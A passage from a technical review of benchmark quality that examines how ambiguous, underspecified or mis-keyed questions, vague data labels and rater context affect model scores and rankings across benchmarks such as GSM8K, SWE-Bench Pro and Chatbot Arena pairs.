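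*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) uses a finer classification for MMLU-Redux, a revised portion of MMLU. It separates unclear questions and unclear options from three faults in the answers: no option is correct, several are, or the key marks the wrong one. If each reading of an ambiguous question makes a different option correct, a reviewer could reasonably record either an unclear question or several correct answers. A count of "unclear" questions may therefore leave out some ambiguous ones.

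Truong and colleagues replaced the simple signal with three statistics. The first is the item-total correlation. The second is a question's average tetrachoric correlation, a measure designed for right-or-wrong data, with every other question. The third, the scalability coefficient, compares a question's covariance with the others to what chance would produce. They tested these on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which Vendrow and colleagues had labeled invalid. All three found invalid questions faster than a measure of how much the models disagreed, but none found all of them.

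They then ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation, using answers from 40 to 91 models per benchmark. Reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each, with two licensed medical professionals reviewing the medical questions and a native speaker reviewing a set of Thai exams. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. A random sample of 50 GSM8K questions would contain four or five of the 88 known to be invalid. The GSM8K reviewer also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed.

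Many of the faults were missing details. Some clinical questions asked for the "second most common" of something without giving a place or year, though the answer depends on both. Others referred to a photograph or chart that the benchmark didn't include. In the Thai exams, some reasoning questions had a single right answer only if the reader shared particular cultural norms.

Other flagged questions were worded fine, but the scoring program rejected correct answers because of their form. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work calls these grading issues. For example, one GSM8K question asks what Peter paid for popsicles and ice cream, and the program accepted "7" but not "7.00". Such a question can look suspicious in the statistics if strong models tend to write prices with two decimal places.

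Truong and colleagues break down the three faults only for the first 100 questions of GSM8K. About 30 were invalid: 28 because of grading, one because of ambiguous wording and one because of a wrong key. At Vendrow and colleagues' rate, 100 questions would include eight or nine badly written ones, and the gap between that and one ambiguous question is too large to put down to chance. Ambiguous wording is a narrower category than bad writing, which probably explains some of the gap. Reviewers may also have recorded a question with two faults under grading alone.

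### What happens to rankings

Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, ranked third from last on GSM8K before revision and second afterwards. This shows that faulty questions can badly distort a ranking when the leading models have nearly the same score. It is weaker evidence about unclear wording, because Truong and colleagues don't say which faults lowered DeepSeek-R1's rank, and grading faults outnumbered ambiguous wording 28 to one in the sample of 100 questions.

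In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of badly written questions more directly. They had language models check questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use, such as stating the question clearly and having only one right answer. They then removed every question that broke two or more rules and ranked ten models again. For comparison, they removed the same number of questions at random, 100 times.

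The rank correlation with the original order, where 1 means no change, was 0.927 after removing the badly written questions and averaged 0.986 after removing questions at random. Without the badly written questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The new order at the top is fragile, because Gemini scored 96.1% on the remaining questions and GPT-5 scored 95.8%.

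Ambiguous questions were among the five most common faults, but so were implausible wrong options, and the study gives no ranking with only the ambiguous questions removed. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, also object that well-written questions may differ from badly written ones in subject or difficulty, which could help a model. To rule this out, researchers would have to repair the bad questions and give both versions to the same models.

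### Questions with no stable best answer

Land and Bikel's audit covered 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three contain maths and science questions, and the other four are preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses to a prompt. The audit flagged the 874 items with a positive Δℓ. GPT-5.4 then reviewed other models' arguments for and against each item's answer key, and classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

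Although only 3% of the unflagged items were faulty, there were over 18,000 of them, so the method missed about 550 faulty items. It flagged about 710 faulty items, which means it missed more than two fifths of all the faulty ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on a rounded percentage and on a language model's verdicts.

Land and Bikel then read the most suspicious items themselves and found three recurring causes. Some benchmarks use mechanical rules that reward the wrong response, and some copied errors from older benchmarks. Other items have no stable best answer because two options are the same, the answer depends on a convention, or two responses are about equally good. In one such item, both responses correctly find that an angle of a parallelogram is 120 degrees and differ only in formatting, yet the answer key marks one as better. Land and Bikel don't report how many items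 have no stable best answer.

These items mostly have low positive values of Δℓ, probably because strong models tend to agree on a different answer when the key is wrong but may give different answers when two are equally defensible. The method is therefore better at finding wrong keys than ambiguous questions. In a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, it flagged only 5 of about 1,300 questions (0.4%), while Vendrow and colleagues judged nearly 9% of their GSM8K sample badly written. The multiple-choice options may also make it easier to tell which reading the author meant.

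The statistic can also flag sound questions. Six of the flagged questions come from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark written and checked by experts. Land and Bikel count these as false alarms and suggest that weak models guessed while stronger ones all chose the same plausible wrong answer. But they assumed GPQA's answer keys were correct, because non-experts can't easily check them. One of the six asks which of four problems are "the most common sources" of certain errors in genomics. The key includes two of the problems, and the models that disagreed mostly added a third. The question sets no threshold for "most common", so it may really be unclear.

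Researchers can look for ambiguity more directly by recording which answers the models gave, as well as whether they were right. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 18 benchmarks of questions about images. It treated the answer key as suspect when most models agreed on another answer, and the question as possibly ambiguous when the two most popular answers were nearly tied or the models gave many different ones.

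These three rules and two others flagged 5,477 of the 8,831 questions left after the team had removed those that were too easy or answerable without the image. Five language models and then human experts reviewed the flagged questions and confirmed 1,569 as defective. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many of these were ambiguous rather than having a wrong key or an unreliable grader, so the confirmed ambiguous questions were at most 18% of the 8,831, and probably well below that.

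### When every model agrees

A correlation can be computed only if some models pass a question and others fail it. If all the models interpret an ambiguous question as its author did, they all pass and the ambiguity goes undetected, which is why Vendrow and colleagues call their counts a lower bound. If all the models interpret it another way, they all fail, and the correlation is undefined because σ(X) is zero.

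Land and Bikel removed questions of both kinds before fitting their curves, but they inspected the 27 that every ordinary language model in the panel had failed. They judged 22 of these mislabelled and the other 5 subjective. One prompt asked how to make escargot, and the answer key marked a one-sentence summary as better than a full recipe.

Universal failure is much weaker evidence of a defective question when the questions are hard. All twelve of Yuan and colleagues' models failed 695 of the original 23,250 image questions, and reviewers found defects in only 27.8% of these. Most of Land and Bikel's items offer only two responses, so a model that guesses is right half the time. More than a hundred models would hardly ever all fail such an item unless something led them to choose the response marked wrong. An image question with no answer options, however, can be too hard for every model.

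Agreement between two models is an even weaker signal. Moore and Diana describe a test on clinical pharmacology questions in which reviewers flagged any question where two models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The reported rates imply that 17 of the 87 questions were defective. The method flagged 11 questions, of which 6 were defective, and missed the other 11 of the 17 defective questions.

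### Why failed questions contain more flaws

All these methods direct reviewers to questions that models fail, which are more likely to be flawed. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions are defective and a strong model fails half of those but only 3% of the sound ones. In 1,000 questions, it fails 25 defective and about 28 sound ones, so 47% of its failures come from defective questions. If a better model still fails half of the defective questions but only 1% of the sound ones, the share rises to 72% on the same benchmark.

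Similarly, in most of the fifteen real benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues revised, faults in the benchmark accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. The share of faulty questions among those that models fail is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share in the whole benchmark. The same caution applies to OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which began with tasks that a strong model often failed.

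Checking questions that models pass would also help show how much more common flaws are among the questions they fail. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) had experts review the 40 bioengineering questions with the highest and lowest accuracy, without telling them which group each question came from. The experts flagged 21 for revision or removal. The paper doesn't report how many of these were in each group, so the flaw rates can't be compared.

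The problem is greatest when developers choose questions because models fail them. Google researchers did this for *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark of simple tasks released in November 2026. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wrote four variants of each question, making 315 families of five.

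Kelly and colleagues then screened the families in two stages. Four people independently answered each original question, and the team dropped 64 families in which fewer than three had answered correctly. After an audit of the remaining 251, the team removed another 115 (46%) for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. It then dropped one variant from each of the 136 families left. The team doesn't say how many of the 115 were ambiguous.

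The human answers did little to reveal unclear wording. A reviewer examined all 248 wrong answers and blamed the question or its answer key for only four. People who happen to interpret a question as intended answer it correctly and may never notice that it has another meaning. The later audit looked for faults directly and also covered the variants and the grader, so there were more faults to find.

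A final check suggests that the screening worked fairly well. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed wrong answers from the 18 models tested on the finished benchmark and flagged 3% as possibly correct or defensible. Fable was one of the 18, so it may share the other models' misreadings, and it didn't review questions that every model passed. One version of a spatial reasoning question is still suspicious because 15 of the 18 models failed it. It accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined. Reviewers had judged all four versions clear, but they may have missed a second reading of this one, or the models may share a weakness that only this version exposes.

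## Experiments that add or remove details in questions with checkable answers

Models do worse on questions that a classifier flags as underspecified, but those questions may also be harder. An experiment can separate the effect of wording from that of difficulty by changing a question's wording while keeping its answer key or tests the same. If scores rise when someone adds missing details, or fall when someone deletes details, the wording probably affected the scores. This holds only if the edit changes nothing else, and an edit can easily lower a question's difficulty or turn it into a different question.

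### Rewriting questions with the answer in view

Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite every question that their classifier had flagged in four benchmarks. They gave the model the original question, the benchmark's answer and the classifier's explanation of what was unclear. They told it to keep the question's core intent, add the necessary context, and make sure that the given answer would fit the new version "without dispute". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered each other's rewrites rather than their own.

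The table gives the word-overlap scores (F1) for the flagged questions before and after rewriting.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

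One version of the paper gives higher scores in its text, such as 57.5% for Gemini on the rewritten FRAMES questions, but its full results show 46.5%, as in the table.

Only Gemini's score on TriviaQA fell, and the scoring method may be the reason. When a language model judged the answers instead, Gemini's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. All the other judged scores also rose, by 8.5 to 24.3 percentage points.

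GPT-4o's word overlap rose more than Gemini's on every benchmark. Unclear wording may affect GPT-4o more, or Gemini may have written more helpful rewrites. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because each model answered only the other's rewrites.

### What the rewrites changed

A rewriter that knows the answer can add hints along with the missing details. Its prompt didn't rule this out, and a question can reveal a lot about its answer without containing any of the same words. The paper includes eight rewrites that changed a wrong answer to a right one, and these alter the questions in several ways.

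| Original question, in brief | Answer key | Change in the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| King of Siam during the sixth deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history | Prajadhipok | Names the attack and its date |
| Developer of the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed a Hungarian composer's father | Almroth Wright | Names the composer and the disease |
| Umbrella term for Rutgers and many Ivy League schools | Colonial colleges | Adds that they date from the colonial period |
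| Richest club in the championship | Manchester City | Replaces "the championship" with the English Premier League |
| Owner of the majority of the US debt | Japan and China | Asks for the two largest foreign holders |
| Code name of the landing barge that supplied hot meals | Operation Neptune | Asks for the code name of the naval phase of the Normandy landings |
| Composer of "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride" | Mendelssohn | Drops the second title and names *A Midsummer Night's Dream* |
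| Second month of the Roman calendar | April | Specifies the early calendar, which began in March |

The rewrite of the Roman calendar question is the kind of repair the experiment was meant to test. It specifies which version of the calendar is meant, which the original did not, but answering still requires knowledge of the months.

The Siam and vaccine questions come from FRAMES and require the model to combine several facts. Naming the attack leaves it little to work out. GPT-4o had originally answered that Siam had no king at the time because the country had become Thailand in 1939, so it had probably picked a later attack. With the rewrite, it no longer had to identify the attack itself. The rewritten Rutgers question contains "colonial", one of the two words in the answer.

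Other rewrites change what the question asks. The Championship is England's second division, and Manchester City play in the first. GPT-4o's original answer, Leicester City, is a club that has recently played in the Championship, so it may fit the original question better than the answer key does. Similarly, foreign holders own only a minority of the US debt, so Japan and China can't own most of it.

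In the Operation Neptune item, the answer key never fitted the original question, which was about a barge. The rewriter made it fit by asking about the operation instead, so GPT-4o's success on the new question does not show that it had misunderstood the old one. In the Wedding March item, Gemini's original answer, Wagner, was correct for the title given in the question. The rewrite makes the item fair by dropping that title, which removes a factual mistake rather than supplying missing detail.

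These eight examples don't show how often each kind of change occurred, because Huang and colleagues selected them. Nobody reviewed the full set by hand. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human review could have kept rewritten questions from becoming too trivial, and they describe the experiment as an upper bound on what better wording could achieve.

### No clear questions for comparison

Huang and colleagues rewrote only the flagged questions. A useful control would have been to give the same rewriter the clear questions and their answers. Any improvement on those questions would measure how much the rewriter's hints help when nothing is missing. For example, if GPT-4o gained 12 percentage points on clear Natural Questions items, only about 8 of the 20 points it gained on the flagged ones could come from repairing unclear wording.

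HotpotQA poses a separate difficulty because the models answered its questions without the articles that can come with them. A rewrite may therefore restore information that the benchmark would normally supply. GPT-4o's 17-point gain is relevant when HotpotQA is used to test memory, but it is weak evidence of how rewriting would affect scores when the articles are included.

The experiment still shows that small changes in wording can affect scores substantially. It's unclear how much of this effect comes from specifying details that the questions left open, and the printed examples suggest that part of it comes from hints and corrections to the answer key.

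### When people write the rewrites

AmbigNQ's workers rewrote each ambiguous question once for each of its answers. Su and Cardie tested ten models on 425 unambiguous questions, 575 ambiguous ones and the 2,460 rewrites of those 575. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models without retrieved passages.

| Model | Unambiguous | Ambiguous | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
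| GPT-4.1 | 68.7% | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.9% | 54.8% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 68.2% | 55.1% | 52.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.4% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.9% | 37.9% | 28.3% |

GPT-4o gained 2 points from the human rewrites, compared with 20 points from the machine rewrites of flagged Natural Questions items. Eight of the ten models did worse on the rewrites than on the ambiguous originals. The stronger models were also much less accurate on the rewrites than on unambiguous questions, which suggests that ambiguous questions are harder for reasons other than their wording.

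But the rewrites cover every reading, including obscure ones. A model that knows only the best known of the four actresses who played a Kelly or Kellie on *The Drew Carey Show* might get the original question right but fail three of the four rewrites. Ambiguous questions have 4.3 rewrites on average, and GPT-4o answered all of them correctly for only 20.2% of the questions. Scoring only the rewrite that matches the original answer key would be a closer parallel to the machine rewriting, but Su and Cardie don't report that score.

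Su and Cardie's results contain a hint about the other way to repair an ambiguous question, which is to accept more answers. They report a lenient score, 64.2% for GPT-4o, but define it in two ways. In their list of metrics, an answer to the ambiguous original counts if it matches the answer to any of the rewrites. In a table caption, the model has to answer at least one rewrite correctly. The first definition fits the numbers better, because when they supplied Wikipedia passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lenient score rose by 6.6 points and its score on the originals by 6.4, while its score on the rewrites fell slightly.

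If that description is right, a longer list of accepted answers raised GPT-4o's score on the same questions from 53.4% to 64.2%, most of the way to the 67.5% for unambiguous questions. All ten models gained between 7 and 11 points. Some gain was unavoidable, because a longer list also gives lucky guesses more chances to match. The results still suggest that much of the drop in scores on ambiguous questions comes from answer keys that list too few answers, which a benchmark's developers can fix without changing the questions.

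### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie checked whether models that notice a question has several readings ask which one is meant, as a person often would. In one test the models judged whether each question was ambiguous, and in another they simply answered it. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, read the responses and recorded any clarifying question, even if the response also included an answer.

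| Model | Ambiguous questions recognised | Clarification sought, ambiguous | Clarification sought, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o recognised about 462 of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only three. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but no more often for ambiguous questions than for unambiguous ones. The first column overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity, because several of them also called most unambiguous questions ambiguous.

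The models' instructions partly explain why they didn't point out the ambiguity, because in the second test Su and Cardie asked them to answer directly. They also ran the models with a setting called "refuse if ambiguous", but GPT-4o still got 53.6% of the ambiguous questions right. If it had refused every question it could recognise as ambiguous, it would have scored about 20% at most, so it evidently kept answering most of them.

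This habit usually raises scores on benchmarks with an answer key. The grader cannot reply to a clarifying question and would mark it wrong, whereas a guess at the most common reading has a fair chance of matching the key. Newer models may behave differently when someone can reply.

### Deleting details from agents' tasks

Researchers can avoid guessing what an unclear question meant by starting with a complete task that models can do, deleting a known detail and keeping the grader unchanged. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with agent tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro.

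A language model first marked the pieces of information in each task that someone could remove, such as a file name, a threshold or a definition. It scored each piece from 0 to 1 for criticality (whether a wrong value would make the task fail) and for guessability (whether an agent could recover the value). The priority for removal was

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name of an output file might have a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, which gives it a priority of 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder might have a guessability of 0.5, which halves its priority. The model then removed one or two pieces and fixed the grammar. In one task, an instruction to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with the exact colour code, became an instruction just to change their colour.

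Agents then attempted each shortened task several times. Write c for the number of successes and S for the set of distinct end states, where an end state is the list of checkpoints that an attempt passed and failed. Pu and colleagues sorted the variants into three classes:

- Outcome-critical: c = 0, so no attempt succeeded.
- Divergent: c > 0 and S has more than one member, so the results varied.
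- Benign: c > 0 and S has one member, so every attempt succeeded.

They discarded variants in which deleting a detail left a different but complete task. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users, an agent that lists every user has completed the task.

The final set contains 285 variants. The table gives the average success rate on the original tasks and on the shortened versions, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The class rows are averages across five models, or four for SWE-Bench Pro.

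| Class | Variants | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 121 | 95% → 10% | 52% → 7% | 83% → 28% |
| Divergent | 94 | 97% → 65% | 67% → 42% | 90% → 90% |
| Benign | 70 | 97% → 94% | 96% → 80% | 96% → 96% |
| All | 285 | 96% → 44% | 66% → 30% | 91% → 73% |

Some of these losses follow from the method. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that their reference models could already do, at least in part, and labelled a deletion outcome-critical because agents failed without the detail. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 scored exactly 0% on the outcome-critical variants and 100% on the other two classes, which suggests that its own attempts had determined the labels. Results from the other models are a fairer measure of the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96% of the original tasks and 45% of the outcome-critical variants made from them, so it could still finish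 some tasks that GPT-5.2 failed when the same detail was missing.

In another run, agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the full task and could reveal the deleted details. The average success rate on MCP-Atlas rose from 44% to 73%. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on the outcome-critical variants rose from 14% to 70%, so much of its loss was due to the missing information.

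The agents in this run were told that the task might lack critical information, but how often they asked questions still varied widely. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its 88% on the original tasks. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on that benchmark. A benchmark that allows clarifying questions therefore also measures how readily a model asks them.

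### Omissions that did little harm

The benign variants show that a missing detail is not always a defect. Across MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, 55 variants lacked something from the original prompt, and the models solved almost as many of these tasks as they had with the original prompts. One variant from TheAgentCompany asked for a job description but omitted that the job was for a newly graduated software engineer. Agents still passed both checkpoints every time, presumably because other material indicated which job was meant.

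An agent can often find a missing detail by exploring its surroundings, but someone who reads only the prompt cannot. This is one reason to distrust counts based on wording alone. But "benign" describes the result of particular attempts, not a permanent property of the task. The average fell from 96% to 80% on TheAgentCompany's benign variants, although there were only 15 of them.

Counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeds is also a forgiving measure. Scores on the divergent SWE-Bench Pro variants do not appear to drop under this measure, but an omission that makes one attempt in three fail would barely change the score. Across all the SWE-Bench Pro variants, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved fell from 96% to 79%, while the average share of checkpoints it passed fell more, from 87.6% to 63.2%.

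The 285 variants can't be used to estimate how often a missing detail is harmless in ordinary benchmarks, because Pu and colleagues chose the mix of classes. Before that selection, 146 of their 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany were outcome-critical and 15 were benign, but the pipeline had favoured details that were important and hard to guess. People who write tasks are more likely to leave out what seems obvious to them, so accidental omissions may do less damage on average.

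Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague phrases, so that "sky blue" became "a specific shade of blue". This could do more harm than deleting the details. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the TheAgentCompany candidates when the details were absent and 19.2% when they were vague. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases encourage confident but wrong assumptions.

### A correct figure with an unclear label

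Yadav and colleagues found something similar when they made the data vague instead of the question. They wrote 22 questions about Indian mutual funds, each with one precise wording and two vague ones, and gave them to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B. In one condition, a lookup tool returned every candidate figure with a clear label. In another, it returned a single record whose field name left unclear what the figure measured.

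For 14 of the questions, the figure in the single record was not the one the question asked for. Three models answered three wordings of each of these questions, giving 126 answers per condition. Of these, 7 were wrong with labelled data and 96 were wrong with the single record. One question asked about the net inflow into equity funds, which is the money invested minus the money withdrawn. The record listed 84,955 under the name "growth", which was a month's change in the funds' total assets. GPT-4.1 reported this figure as the net inflow, but the true inflow was 29,329 (both in units of ten million rupees).

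The labelled data included the right answer and the single record did not, so the two conditions differ in more than the labels. A model given the single record could do well only by pointing out the problem or asking for more information. Across all the questions with a usable single record, the models asked the user something in 1 of 162 answers. An AI coder marked the answers using stricter rules than the study's own definition of an error, so the 96 is probably somewhat high. A person with financial training rechecked 50 answers and mostly agreed with the AI coder about which were wrong.

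To isolate the effect of the labels, Yadav and colleagues tested three small models with the same single record but renamed its fields accurately. When the record was about a different company, fund, plan or method, the models attached the question's label to the wrong figure in 10 of 54 cases, down from 42. When the record held a measure closely related to the requested one, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow, the number of these errors barely fell, from 59 to 57 out of 72. The researchers consider this result only suggestive because the overall effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

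Rewording the questions to name the field they needed did not help either. Wrong answers across all conditions went from 131 to 130 out of 558. A benchmark that supplies tables or documents can therefore be unclear even if every question is precise, and a reviewer who reads only the questions would miss the problem.

Some newer models still made the mistake. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 99 of 126 answers with the single record, while GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 and usually noted the missing information or asked about it.

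In a second experiment, eleven current models received real price records for ten funds and questions about returns. Some questions stated the plan or how the investor had paid in, and others left one of these out. When the question stated these details, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were right every time and most of the other models were right on 75% to 99% of the questions, so the models could generally do the arithmetic.

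When the question left something open, 149 of 713 answers (21%) gave a figure without mentioning the choice, counting only answers that two AI readers interpreted the same way. Five models gave 140 of the 149, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned the choice in every counted answer. In 81 of the 149, the models assumed a lump sum, although the user had written of "investing" since 2021.

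Even the answers that gave the returns for both plans usually followed the table's column order, and 130 of 145 mentioned the plan in the first column before the other. When the researchers swapped the columns, the plan mentioned first changed in 61 of 84 matched pairs. A grader that reads only the first figure in a response could therefore mark the same answer differently depending on the column order.

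### Judges that pass a silent choice

An answer that uses the wrong reading can still match the data exactly, so it is difficult for an automatic grader to catch. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge the 162 answers based on single records, and varied whether it knew the intended reading, saw the data, and had a dictionary explaining what each field measured. The earlier coding had classed 96 of these answers as wrong and 61 as acceptable. In 44 of the wrong answers, the answering model had attached a false label to a figure, and in the other 52 it had answered under another reading without saying so.

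| Intended reading given | Other material | False labels identified (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

Showing the judge the data without the dictionary raised the number of wrong answers it passed from 18 to 43. The figure in the response also appeared in the record, and the judge apparently treated the match as confirmation. Adding the dictionary solved this problem when the judge was also given the intended reading.

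Without the intended reading, the judge still rejected every false label if it had the dictionary, but it passed 42 of the 52 silent choices. The silent choices all answered vague questions, and the judge's instructions were to check whether each response answered the question as asked. By that standard the judge was arguably right to pass them, because a figure for one plan answers a question that doesn't specify the plan. Yadav and colleagues count such an answer as wrong because it doesn't tell the user which plan the figure describes.

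A benchmark's developers can give the judge the intended reading of a question, which an assistant's operator usually can't do. But the judge would then penalise a model for choosing a different reasonable reading, unless the rubric also accepts answers that state their interpretation. Yadav and colleagues did not test the judge with such a rubric, or with the separate reference answers they recommend. Their most effective judge rejected 23 of the 61 acceptable answers, so stricter grading would have introduced new errors.

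## Experiments that give raters the missing context

Chat benchmarks usually have no answer key, so researchers can't reword a question and check responses against the same answer. Raters also have to imagine who is asking. Malaviya and colleagues therefore invented a user for each query, described that user to the raters, and measured how their verdicts changed.

### Inventing a user for each query

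The context is a set of follow-up questions and answers, as if the assistant had asked for details before replying. For "Is coffee good for you?", one question is whether the user has hypertension, and the answer is yes. When the user requests a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, the questions cover the budget, the preferred activities and who else is going.

The questions come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which each wrote a list for the 1,881 queries that all three judged to need context. The team used one model's list for each query, chosen at random, and an average of 9.3 questions per query passed the three models' check for importance. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question, keeping the answers consistent with one another.

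The people who checked a sample judged 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete, and about 76% of the questions important. At that rate, a typical context contains about two details that most checkers would consider unimportant, and raters had to take these into account too.

The experiment compares three conditions. In the "no context" condition, which is how chat benchmarks normally work, models and raters see only the query. In the "raters only" condition, models answer the bare query, but raters also see the context. In the "raters and models" condition, both see the same context.

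Malaviya and colleagues tested three pairs of models that were adjacent on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at the time. Five autoraters judged each pair on all 1,881 queries. The team drew these autoraters from a pool of seven models, leaving out the two being compared because models tend to rate their own writing higher. People recruited through Prolific judged 100 items per pair in each condition, with three people per item, for a total of 2,700 verdicts.

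### How much agreement rose

Raters agreed more often with context than without it in every comparison.

| Pair | Raters | No context | Raters only | Raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| | Autoraters | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| | Autoraters | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
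| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| | Autoraters | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

All six increases for autoraters were statistically significant. Among the six for people, only the largest was, the rise from 66.0% to 74.7%.

These rates overstate how much the raters agree, because some agreement happens by chance. Three people choosing at random between two responses and a tie would average 63%, or 75% if they never chose a tie.

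How people voted can be worked out from the published figures. The win rates leave out items on which all three people gave different verdicts. For GPT-4o against Gemini without context, the win rates are consistent with 82 items, so 18 of the 100 had no majority. An agreement rate of 70.67% then implies 30 unanimous verdicts and 52 two-to-one splits. The same calculation for all three pairs gives the totals below, out of 300 items per condition.

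| Verdicts | No context | Raters only | Raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three people agreed | 77 | 93 | 107 |
| Two agreed | 170 | 175 | 161 |
| All three differed | 53 | 32 | 32 |

Giving raters the missing context reduced three-way splits by 40%. But even when the models had the context too, raters agreed unanimously on only about a third of the items.

### Context or a checklist?

Raters who received context also received a new procedure. Without context, autoraters only had to judge which response was better. With context, they had to check whether each response took account of each answer, then choose the response that met more of these requirements. Human raters with context also had to mark which details each response satisfied before giving an overall verdict.

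Raters who count the same nine things will tend to agree, even if those things have little to do with the quality of a response. The study can't separate this effect from the effect of the context, because it has no raters who got the context without the counting procedure and none who got a checklist with no facts about the user.

Malaviya and colleagues also looked at items where one response satisfied more of the details than the other. People agreed on 77% to 83% of these verdicts, which the paper presents as a sign that context supplies more objective criteria. But raters who simply counted the details each response satisfied would produce the same result. The published gains of 9 to 15 points are wrong because the baseline row for people repeats the autoraters' rates. Against people's own baseline, the gains are 11 to 13 points, and part of that comes from selecting items on which one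 response was visibly ahead.

Studies of checklists suggest that using one can change raters' verdicts even when it supplies no missing context. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write yes-or-no checklists from the query, with no information about a user. Eight autoraters then judged 885 pairs of responses that people had labelled. Six of the eight agreed least with the human labels when they had no checklist.

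But *Judge Anything* (2025), which tested judges on images and other media as well as text, found that checklists generally helped when a judge scored single responses and didn't help, or did harm, when it compared two. Both studies measured how well autoraters matched people, whereas Malaviya and colleagues measured how well raters matched each other. The two studies therefore suggest that the procedure may well have contributed to the rise in agreement, but they can't show how much.

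The same problem affects the finding about style. Raters explained their verdicts in writing, and GPT-4o classified the explanations as based on surface criteria, such as tone, length and formatting, or content criteria, such as correctness and relevance. When raters had context, the share based on surface criteria fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. But the prompt that gave autoraters context also told them to mention which aspects of the context the better response had handled well, and "context adherence" counted as a content criterion. The autoraters' explanations would therefore have shifted towards content even if they had reached their verdicts in the same way as before.

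### Which model won

The next table gives human raters' verdicts as numbers of items, calculated from the published percentages, and the autoraters' verdicts as win rates. In each cell, the figure for the first model in the pair comes first.

| Pair | Condition | People | Autoraters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | No context | 33 to 40, 9 ties | 39.07% to 53.00% |
| | Raters only | 38 to 47, 8 ties | 53.69% to 46.04% |
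| | Raters and models | 48 to 30, 13 ties | 68.05% to 31.79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | No context | 47 to 30, 3 ties | 47.36% to 47.07% |
| | Raters only | 39 to 31, 15 ties | 44.86% to 54.57% |
| | Raters and models | 50 to 22, 18 ties | 75.29% to 24.49% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | No context | 33 to 46, 6 ties | 55.16% to 39.16% |
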